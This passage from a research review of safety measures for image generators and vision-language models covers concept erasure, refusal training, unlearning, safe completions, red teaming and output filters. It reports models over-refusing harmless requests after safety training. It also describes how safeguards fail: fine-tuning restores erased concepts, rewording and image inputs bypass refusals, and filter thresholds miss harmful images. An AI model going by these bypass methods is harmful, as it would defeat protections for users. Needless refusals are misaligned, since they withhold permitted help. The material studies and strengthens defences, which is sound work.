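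Small differences between these methods mean little. Both teams ran the original model on the same prompts with the same detector and threshold, yet one counted 810 exposed body parts and the other 646. For an erasure method called CA, the counts were 176 and 838. This gap suggests that how a team sets up a method can matter more than which method it picks.

Most of this research also uses models from 2022. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) tested newer generators called diffusion transformers with 100 sexually explicit prompts. The best earlier method left 61.3% of the images risky, and the paper's new method left 45.9%. Han and Li acknowledge that part of ForceForget would need changes to work on FLUX.

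### Text encoders that redirect harmful prompts

A developer can also leave the image network unchanged and retrain the text encoder. Safe-CLIP does this, and in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment it reduced unsafe output more than data filtering did. Each training example contains a safe picture, its caption, and a harmful version of each. Training moves the encodings of the harmful items towards those of their safe counterparts, so that the image generator receives a safer encoding of a harmful prompt.

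Some harmful captions are paired with safe captions that match them poorly. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found a caption about a gun on a table next to a child paired with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. Safe-CLIP also pushes each harmful caption away from every other safe caption in the same batch, even one about a child at a table. SafeR-CLIP instead pairs each harmful caption with the safe one closest in meaning. It starts training with similar pairs and adds harder ones later.

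| Text encoder | Unsafe output, I2P | Accuracy at recognising objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 37.1% | 74.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe data only | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 16.1% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.0% | 60.2% |

Both encoders cut unsafe output by more than half, and SafeR-CLIP kept more of CLIP's general knowledge. SafeR-CLIP's accuracy fell by 14 points, but about half of that drop may be unrelated to safety, since fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered accuracy by 7 points. The accuracy test involved labelling photographs without task-specific training, so it doesn't directly measure how much worse the generated pictures are.

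CLIP also has an image encoder, which some vision-language models use. When Yousaf and colleagues put SafeR-CLIP's image encoder into LLaVA, the share of unsafe captions for a set of nude photographs fell from 75.5% to 25.4%.

Negative prompting, a much simpler measure that gives the generator a list of things to avoid with every request, did better on image generation. It reduced unsafe output to 12.3% without any training. However, *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can remove such outside measures, just as they can delete a filter. They could also replace a retrained encoder with the original.

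### Harmful words inside pictures

Newer image generators can write legible text, so they can put a racial slur on a cheerful picture of a panda holding a sign. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues found in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, FLUX and DeepFloyd IF all did this readily. They then tested whether ESD, Safe-CLIP and AURA (a method for making language models less toxic) could prevent it.

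A good method would garble offensive words and leave the rest alone, but the methods tested mostly made the models worse at writing any text. With Safe-CLIP, the average number of characters separating the requested word from the text in the picture rose from 1.4 to 9.3 for offensive words, but also from 2.3 to 8.9 for harmless ones. AURA was only slightly more selective. ESD ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could hardly spell even without it.

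Like AlignGuard, the team's own method uses matched pictures. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures that differed by one word, then trained the model to draw the harmless version when given the offensive prompt. They trained only the few layers that draw text, because training more layers worked much worse.

After this training, people could recognise 27% of the offensive words, down from 79%. Recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. This is more selective than the earlier methods, but a model that gets nearly half of its harmless words wrong would be of little use for making posters.

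### Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning

Black Forest Labs is one of the few companies to publish safety-training results for a current image generator. It reports that rounds of targeted fine-tuning for FLUX.2 reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. These figures cover only child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. Some of the attacks were requests to combine several people or pictures into one forbidden image.

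Those earlier versions were trained on filtered data but still had between 4 and 50 times as many vulnerabilities as the finished models, so filtering alone was not enough. The results don't show how much filtering contributed, since that would require a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data.

Human labellers also recorded how the models avoided producing a forbidden image, such as by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. Black Forest Labs used these records to refine its fine-tuning. After outside testing of the largest open-weight model, FLUX.2 [dev], the company ran another round of safety fine-tuning and then a final test with about 2,800 prompts.

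Black Forest Labs describes the training only as inhibiting behaviours and suppressing concepts, which could mean preference training, concept erasure or something else. It does not report absolute failure rates or how many harmless requests the fine-tuned models handle worse. It notes that the models still rank highly for general image quality.

### Do the changes last?

People often fine-tune open-weight image generators for innocent reasons, such as teaching a model to draw their dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often the models drew a gun before and after fine-tuning.

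| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

ESD and Co-Erasing appeared very effective at first but lost much of their effect after fine-tuning on new photographs, even though the photographs had nothing to do with guns. ResAlign and SHACE, the team's own method, are designed to remain effective after fine-tuning. The differences of a few points on ordinary prompts may be due to chance, but SHACE's advantage on adversarial prompts is large.

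SHACE builds on the observation that fine-tuning leaves some of the model's attention heads almost unchanged. Li, Xiong and colleagues think an erasure that alters these stable heads is easily undone, because later training tends to bring them back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the erasure elsewhere. When the team froze no heads, the rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after the dog photographs.

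The explanation for this result is less certain. Freezing 30 heads at random, or the 30 least stable, kept the rate on ordinary prompts at 4% after fine-tuning, slightly better than SHACE. Both versions were weaker than SHACE against adversarial prompts, but they were already weaker before fine-tuning. Limiting how much of the model the erasure changes may matter more than choosing the right heads.

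Someone who wants to restore the erased content can train the model on pictures of it instead of pictures of dogs. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and similar methods offer no general guarantee against this. Black Forest Labs did not measure FLUX.2's resistance to such training, but expects its own fine-tuning of the model to increase the expertise, data and computing power an attacker would need.

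## Does refusal training work when the request comes as a picture?

Refusal training teaches a vision-language model when to decline a request. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a suitable refusal, and fine-tunes the model to make those refusals more likely. For each example, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log π(refusal | image, request)

Here π is the probability that the model gives the refusal. If training raises it from 1% to 90%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1.

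A model that trained only on these examples could learn to refuse nearly everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers:

total loss = loss on harmful requests + γ × loss on harmless requests

The developer chooses γ. A larger value does more to protect ordinary answers and puts less weight on refusing.

Unlike data filtering, refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak or further fine-tuning can bring it out. The method overlaps with preference training, where the preferred answer to a harmful request is often a refusal. But preference data also includes a worse answer for the model to move away from, which refusal examples lack.

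### How a picture can weaken a refusal

Most vision-language models contain a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful written requests. Those refusals may not carry over to requests that include images, because part of the meaning can be in the picture. For example, "How do I make this?" is a harmless question when it comes with a photo of a cake, but a harmful one when it comes with a photo of a bomb.

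A picture can also weaken refusals when the text is harmful by itself. For an early benchmark, *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on 300 harmful questions. The model tended to refuse when the image was unrelated to the question and to answer when it was relevant. The researchers argued that a relevant image activates the part of the model that connects pictures with words, which is usually trained on data without safety examples.

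### VLGuard

Training a language model to handle images can weaken its refusals even of text-only requests. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built from, on 200 harmful written questions. LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5% of them, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna.

Part of the cause was harmful material in LLaVA's fine-tuning data, where a classifier flagged 247 samples. Retraining without those samples lowered the rate only to 22.5%, still above that of the language model LLaVA started from. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B had lost less safety, and the same cleaning reversed most of that loss, lowering the rate from 10% to 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for its language model.

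Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with answers, which GPT-4V wrote. For a harmful image, the answer explains why the image is harmful. Each harmless image comes with one harmless request and one harmful one, so the model can't decide whether to refuse from the picture alone.

The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered after different kinds of fine-tuning. FigStep is a separate set of harmful requests that arrive as images.

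| Fine-tuning data | Harmful images | Harmful requests about harmless images | FigStep | Harmless written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 73% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Text-only safety data, plus 5,000 ordinary examples | 57% | 85% | 87% | not reported |
| VLGuard alone | 0% | 0.5% | not reported | 42% |
| VLGuard, plus 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 81% |

Training on safety data without pictures did little to prevent harmful answers to requests with pictures. Training on VLGuard nearly eliminated harmful answers, but a model trained on it alone refused more than half of the harmless questions, including one about how to stop a Python program. Adding ordinary examples to the training data prevented most of these mistaken refusals. A model trained without any examples about privacy still learned to refuse harmful images involving privacy. The whole procedure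 took less than an hour on two processors.

These results are impressive for such a small dataset, but VLGuard's test questions came from the same process as its training questions, so a model could do well on them by learning patterns in their phrasing rather than recognising danger.

### Reacting to surface words

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal training largely taught the model to associate certain words with answering or refusing. The model learned these associations from VLGuard's training data, where some opening words were far more common in harmless questions and the word "share" appeared only in harmful requests.

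To test this, Chen and colleagues reworded the questions to open differently but keep their meaning. They used VLGuard's questions to compare several ways of making LLaVA-1.5-7B safer.

| Method | Harmful questions answered | After rewording | Harmless questions refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Data filtering | 65.7% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
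| Refusal training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The 55% figure somewhat overstates the weakness, because a question counted as answered if any of three rewordings worked. With a single rewording, the refusal-trained model answered 24.7%. This objection applies less to the results for harmless questions, because the model refused nearly all of them after one rewording. The model became less likely to refuse when the researchers hid the word "share" from it, which supports their explanation.

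This comparison is a poor test of filtering. Chen and colleagues filtered LLaVA's pretraining data with Llama Guard 3 Vision, which caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' tests of LlavaGuard. Filtering appears useless here, possibly because the filter removed very little.

### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model without training it on example refusals. The model therefore has less opportunity to link refusals to particular words.

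One version, NPO (negative preference optimisation), resembles DPO with the preferred answer left out:

loss = −(2 / β) × log σ(−β × log(π(x) / π₀(x)))

Here x is harmful data, π is its probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.45 when the data becomes a quarter as likely. The other version, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal response to harmful material towards random numbers. Both versions also train on harmless examples to preserve ordinary skills.

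Unlearning held up much better after rewording, and it lowered accuracy on standard questions about images by only about one or two percentage points. Before any rewording, the refusal-trained model explicitly refused 99.8% of VLGuard's harmful questions, while the model trained with RMU, an unlearning method, refused only 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. Irrelevant answers protect against misuse, but they are a bad response to someone who asks about self-harm or doesn't realise that a request is dangerous. A company could combine the methods, using unlearning for dangerous instructions and training the model to respond properly to people at risk.

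Preference training can have the same problem with surface words. Chen and colleagues found that one opening word also dominates the questions in SPA-VL, the preference dataset described earlier.

### Newer models

Newer models refuse openly harmful requests about as often in images as in text. *MUSE* (2026) tested six models on 200 harmful requests in different formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of the requests as text and 96% as images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% and 96%. The four models that accept audio and video refused between 90% and 99% of the requests in those formats.

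The exception was the older GPT-4o, which refused 96% of the text requests but only 71% of the image requests. It still never fully complied with an image request, and some of the replies that weren't refusals didn't address the request. The 200 requests come from well-known public lists, so developers may have trained their models on very similar ones.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent gap on standard tests. The table gives the safety scores it reports, where higher is better.

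| Model | Text, standard tests | Images and text, standard tests | Text, under attack | Images and text, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

Under attack, all four models did far better with images than with text alone. This probably reflects weaker image attacks rather than stronger defences, since researchers have spent longer refining attacks on text. The image scores of GPT-5.2 and Grok rose under attack, although the report's abstract describes substantial declines for every model with both images and text.

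Requests that spread their meaning across text and picture remain harder. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, all released before 2026, on 3,801 harmful pairs of images and text. Some pairs were openly harmful, while others combined text and a picture that were each innocent alone. The share of harmful answers was 11% for the largest Qwen3-VL, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4, 34% for Gemini 3 Pro and 56% for DeepSeek-VL2.

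Refusals generally became rarer as the text became less explicit. When both the text and the picture looked harmless, the models often misunderstood the request, and the share of relevant answers fell to about 51%. Some of the apparent safety in these cases may therefore come from confusion, and a more capable model that understood the request could give a more harmful answer.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before answering makes models less safe, but the effect varies widely between models. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 12.8% to 14.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 11.3% to 15.3% for the largest Qwen3-VL, and from 14.7% to 43.7% for a small Llama model. The evidence for a general rule is weak because so much of it comes from one small model.

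Refusals also matter in models that generate images. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports that the open models it tested never refused, while most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusals, including cases where the surrounding system blocked the request.

### Refusing harmless requests

Every request in MME-Safety is harmful, so a model that refused everything would have a harmful-answer rate of zero. A fair test also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that look suspicious.

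Chen and colleagues' results show why the harmless questions used for testing should differ from the training examples. After refusal training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless questions, but its refusal rate on harmless questions from SPA-VL rose from 15% to 69%, even though those questions had not been reworded. Testing only on VLGuard would have missed most of this increase in refusals. When the model was trained with RMU instead, it refused 18% of the SPA-VL questions.

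The choice of ordinary examples also matters, and a mixture that works for one model may not suit another. According to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA stayed helpful after training on VLGuard, but InternVL2-8B became overcautious and noticeably less helpful. The researchers attribute LLaVA's result to ordinary examples that matched its original training data.

Refusals of harmless requests are now fairly rare in the best commercial models, at least in developers' own tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1% and GPT-6 Astra 2.2%. Astra refused more harmless requests than Sol, but it also responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests, up from Sol's 94.3%. OpenAI reports that, across a broader set of topics, Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer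 harmless ones.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, responded to a technical question about igniting fireworks. o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused when it sounded suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Refusal training had taught the model to judge the user's intent, which is easy to disguise and often unclear even when the user isn't hiding it.

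Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the answer instead. The new policy defines an answer as unsafe if it would meaningfully help someone cause harm. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give instructions. It should still refuse when a user openly states a harmful aim.

The model first learns from written examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

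reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness, whereas in Safe RLHF-V, which subtracts a penalty for harm, a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. But a fully helpful answer with a small violation, scoring 0.7 for safety, would earn a reward of 0.7, more than the safe answer's 0.6. The method therefore depends on how strictly the judge scores borderline answers.

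Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

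Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy provided stronger evidence. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of its answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower.

Judging the answer rather than the request should work well for images, because a photograph rarely shows why someone uploaded it. But the main results combine requests with and without images, so they can't confirm this. The method also needs a judge that is reliable on safety questions about images, and the reward models in MM-RLHF were not.

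Other developers' models now behave similarly. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer stock refusals than their predecessors, although a newer Qwen model gave more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested ten models and found that open ones such as Qwen2.5-Omni often refused briefly, while closed ones such as Meta's Muse Spark tended to warn the user and suggest something safer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal but steering the model to explain it and offer alternatives.

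This shift makes older measurements less useful. In their main tests on written questions, Zong and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. A newer model that gave a careful, safe answer could fail such a test.

### Image results in system cards

OpenAI tests its models with forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, and measures the share of responses that are safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure counts a bare refusal and a useful safe answer the same, so it can't show whether safe completions have made the model more helpful with images.

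Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety results only as changes from Gemini 3 Pro, with −0.33% for image inputs and +0.10% for text. Google calls only the increases "non-egregious", which suggests that a rise means more violations and that the image result is a slight improvement. The card also describes unjustified refusals as low. But it doesn't give the underlying failure rate, without which a change of a third of a percentage point means little. Outside tests such as *MUSE*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of harmful image requests, give absolute rates, but only for openly harmful requests.

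## What do red teaming and output filters add in deployed products?

Red teaming finds faults but doesn't fix them. If a tester gets a video generator to produce a gory clip and reports it, the generator can still produce the same clip until somebody changes the model or the filters around it. An output filter reduces harm directly by blocking a harmful picture before the user sees it, but the model can still generate more.

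### From a finding to a fix

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the company used external testers' findings to tune its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. The testers tried to make Sora 2, which generates video with sound, produce forbidden clips in categories such as sexual content, self-harm, extremism and gore. They also uploaded forbidden material and tried to get around the safeguards in the rest of the product.

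Suppose testers find that a violence classifier scores beatings without blood at 0.4, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would block those clips the same day, but also harmless clips with similar scores, perhaps boxing matches. Retraining the classifier on labelled beatings and boxing matches takes longer but might separate the two. The developer can also retrain the generator, as Black Forest Labs did when it fine-tuned FLUX.2 [dev] again after outside testing.

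The testers' prompts remain useful after the faults they exposed are fixed. OpenAI sorted thousands of them by policy area, generated clips from them, graded the clips and turned the set into an automated test. A developer can rerun such a test after every change to a filter to see whether an old fault has returned.

A fixed test becomes less informative the longer a developer tunes against it, because the filters get better at handling those particular prompts. The main remedy is to bring in new testers with new ideas. Even if n prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 2,800 prompts, roughly the size of the final test of FLUX.2 [dev], that is about one in 900. Attackers may also write prompts quite unlike the testers', and this limit doesn't apply to those.

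### Testing for child sexual abuse material

A red teamer normally asks a model for prohibited content, checks the output and saves any failures for the developers. With CSAM, a successful attempt would create an illegal image, and saving it would be possession. Good intentions are not a general defence in the United States, nor were they in Britain when the UK government proposed a change in November 2025. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce such images.

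Without that kind of permission, developers have to test the parts of a system separately. They can run written requests through a prompt filter with the generator switched off, so that no image is created. They can also have an image classifier tested on material that a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children already holds lawfully, as OpenAI did with the classifier it released in November 2026.

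Researchers can also test a model with a harmless stand-in for abuse images. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues studied whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents a model from making such images. They tested whether their models could draw a child wearing glasses. This measures how well a model can put a child into a picture after the filtering, without anyone having to make illegal images. But glasses are easy to draw, so the result may not carry over to abuse images.

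These limits leave a gap in what companies publish. The results for Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 include no separate figures for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but its card for Images 2.0 includes no results from them.

### How much Sora 2's filters catch

Sora 2's filters first check the user's request. After Sora 2 generates the video, other models check its frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. These models include classifiers for CSAM and a larger monitoring model that OpenAI trained to reason about its policies.

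OpenAI tested the filters on clips from a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2 that tries to follow every request. This version produces many harmful clips for the test, and the model's own refusals can't inflate the filters' measured performance.

| Category | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
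| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters missed fewer harmful clips about self-harm than about any other topic, but they also wrongly blocked more harmless ones. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because it considers missing a harmful clip about suicide much worse than blocking a harmless one.

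In ordinary use, the filter could still block more harmless clips than violent ones. If one clip in 100 were violent, it would block about 95 violent clips and about 300 harmless ones out of every 10,000 clips. However, harmless clips from ordinary users should cause fewer mistakes than the red teamers' clips in this test.

The table can't show how many harmful clips reached Sora 2's users. A model with safety training should produce fewer harmful clips. But those it still produces may be the hardest to recognise, in which case the filters would catch a smaller share of them.

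Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out in *VSG-Safe* that harmful content in video is often spread across several frames and depends on how the people and objects in them relate to each other. For example, one frame might show a raised hand and another a person on the floor. Each could pass as harmless, even though the full clip shows an assault. Existing systems mostly check frames one at a time or as a plain sequence, so they can miss these relationships. The problem now affects some image products too, because OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can animate pictures as GIFs.

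### Two filters around ChatGPT Images 2.0

The best public data on how safety layers work together comes from ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. A prompt filter checks each request, and an image filter checks the picture. To test the filters, OpenAI let the model generate pictures from prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined which pictures violated the policy. OpenAI then checked which of those pictures each filter would have stopped.

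The product has an instant mode, which draws the picture straight away, and a thinking mode, which reasons first and can search the web. OpenAI trained thinking mode with safe completions to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The middle rows of the table are derived from OpenAI's totals.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
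| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image filter only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of violating images caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed images, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

#### Overlap between the filters

A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of images that both miss would be

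violating images × image filter's miss rate × prompt filter's miss rate

In instant mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If these misses were independent, both filters would miss 2.9% of the images, or 20, but they actually both missed 27. In thinking mode, the image filter missed 23.1% and the prompt filter missed 52.2%. The same calculation gives 56 images missed by both, and the actual number was 58.

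So the filters' mistakes were only slightly related in instant mode and hardly at all in thinking mode. This is close to what a developer would want, and it makes sense because one filter checks the request and the other checks the picture. A mild request can lead to a gruesome image, and a request that looks harmful can still produce an innocent-looking picture.

The prompt filter was still less valuable than the image filter. Removing it would have let through 60 more violating images in instant mode, compared with 129 more if the image filter were removed. A prompt filter also saves computing power, which these counts don't measure, because it can stop a request before the image is generated.

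#### Overlap between training and filters

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as instant mode, but the share of all images that were violating and got past the filters was almost the same in both modes. The filters caught 96.1% of violating images in instant mode. At that rate, they would have missed about 18 in thinking mode instead of 58.

This is probably because safe completions and filters work well on the same cases. A bluntly explicit request is easy for a trained model to redirect and easy for a filter to catch, so training mostly removes images that would never have reached a user and leaves the borderline ones. The drop in the prompt filter's recall from 77.2% to 47.8% fits this explanation, because the requests that still led to violating images in thinking mode apparently had less obvious wording.

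This was not a controlled test of safe completions, though, because the two modes differ in their reasoning and access to tools as well as in their training. A web search might supply details that make a picture more harmful, or the reasoning might help the model notice a problem without special training. OpenAI also ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode, because the first run produced too few violating images to measure the filters well, so some prompts may count more than others.

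The numbers of missed images are also small. By a rough calculation, the true rate of missed images in thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower to about 50% higher than in instant mode, and the repeated prompts add to the uncertainty. A proper experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with safe completions and one without, and run both on the same prompts with the same tools and filters.

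Training would have other benefits even if it didn't reduce the number of missed images. It would still give some protection if both filters failed, when these prompts would produce violating images about 22% of the time in instant mode and 7% in thinking mode. Users also get a picture instead of an error message, which helps those who had a legitimate purpose but worded their prompt badly.

The test also can't count harmful pictures that the grader fails to recognise, and the image filter may miss the same ones.

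A persistent user can also try many prompts. If each attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of producing a violating image, someone who tried 80 prompts of this kind would have about even odds of seeing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why companies monitor accounts as well as images. For Sora 2, OpenAI combines automated checks with human review to find patterns of misuse, and can penalise users or remove their videos.

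#### The cost of another layer

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 does not report how often the filters blocked harmless requests, so a system that blocked every request would have scored 100%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an image generator built into a chatbot, which can refuse a request before it reaches the filters. In one test, OpenAI compared the filters alone with the filters and the chatbot's refusals together.

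| Protection | Unsafe results | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filters alone | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Filters and chatbot refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |

Adding the refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled the number of harmless requests that failed. Many companies would hesitate to accept that tradeoff. Safe completions could be a better option because a user with a harmless request would at least get some picture. OpenAI has not published the equivalent comparison for its newer image models.

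### Images 2.5 by type of harm

OpenAI broke down its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 by policy area. The table shows those for the product's Sunburst model, again on prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
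| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The 89.1% figure for sexual content may include a few requests for which the model would have drawn an acceptable picture. OpenAI labels the column "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but its definition also covers requests stopped before any image existed. The test of Images 2.0 avoids this ambiguity because it counted only pictures that the grader had judged.

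Wrongdoing was the weakest category. The model usually drew something safe, but when it didn't, an unsafe image appeared about 22% of the time, compared with less than 1% for sexual content. Pictures that might help someone commit a crime are hard to recognise because the same diagram of a lock could be meant for a locksmith or a burglar.

Some of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single image. Those for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39, so the true failure rate could be several percent despite the perfect result.

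Comparisons between cards are even less reliable. When OpenAI ran Images 2.0 on the newer test as a baseline, 1.64% of the prompts led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. The equivalent rates in that model's own card were 0.87% and 0.84%, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed. Within the newer test, the fall from 1.64% to Sunburst's 1.09% was not statistically significant, although Sunburst produced safe images slightly more often.

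### Outside tests of products and filters

Independent researchers get much worse results than the companies do. In *A Safety Report*, Ma and colleagues tested two commercial image generators on a public set of harmful prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results for 52% of the prompts and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 for 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

The two products failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a harmful request without telling the user and generate a milder image. Seedream 4.5 usually either blocked the request or produced the harmful image, so safety depended on whether its filter detected the harm.

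These rates are much worse than the 99% that OpenAI reports for its own products. But the tests used different prompts, judges and policies, and models from different companies, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from better safeguards.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three widely available filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. They generated images with five open-weight models and had eight people rate 1,500 of them, with at least four ratings per image. They then ran the filters on the same images. Each cell gives the filter's recall, with its precision in brackets.

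| Category | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30% (98%) | 71% (65%) | 20% (10%) |
| Violence and gore | 69% (93%) | 63% (94%) | 37% (59%) |
| Self-harm | 15% (93%) | 65% (18%) | 59% (9%) |
| Hate speech | 4% (4%) | 7% (100%) | 56% (22%) |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8% (5%) | 0% (0%) | 32% (10%) |

All three filters missed many harmful images, but some of the failures would be easy to fix. Giakoumoglou and colleagues blocked an image when its score reached 0.5. They also calculated how often each filter scored a harmful image higher than a harmless one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect filter. OpenAI's filter caught only 15% of the self-harm images, but its AUC for them was 0.95, which means it ranked the images very well and the threshold was too high. A company could catch far more of them by lowering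 the threshold, though it would also block some more harmless images.

For stereotypes, every filter had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would give good results. OpenAI's filter also had an AUC of 0.49 for hate speech. This is partly because neither OpenAI's filter nor ShieldGemma has a category for hateful images or stereotypes. The team used the highest score from their other categories instead, so this part of the test shows a gap in what the products cover rather than a failure at something they were built to do.

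Two other choices made the filters look worse. The main results count images as unsafe even if people rated them only mildly harmful, and a company might reasonably allow those images. The raters also agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes than about sex and violence, and all eight came from a Greek cultural background, so people in other countries might find different images offensive.

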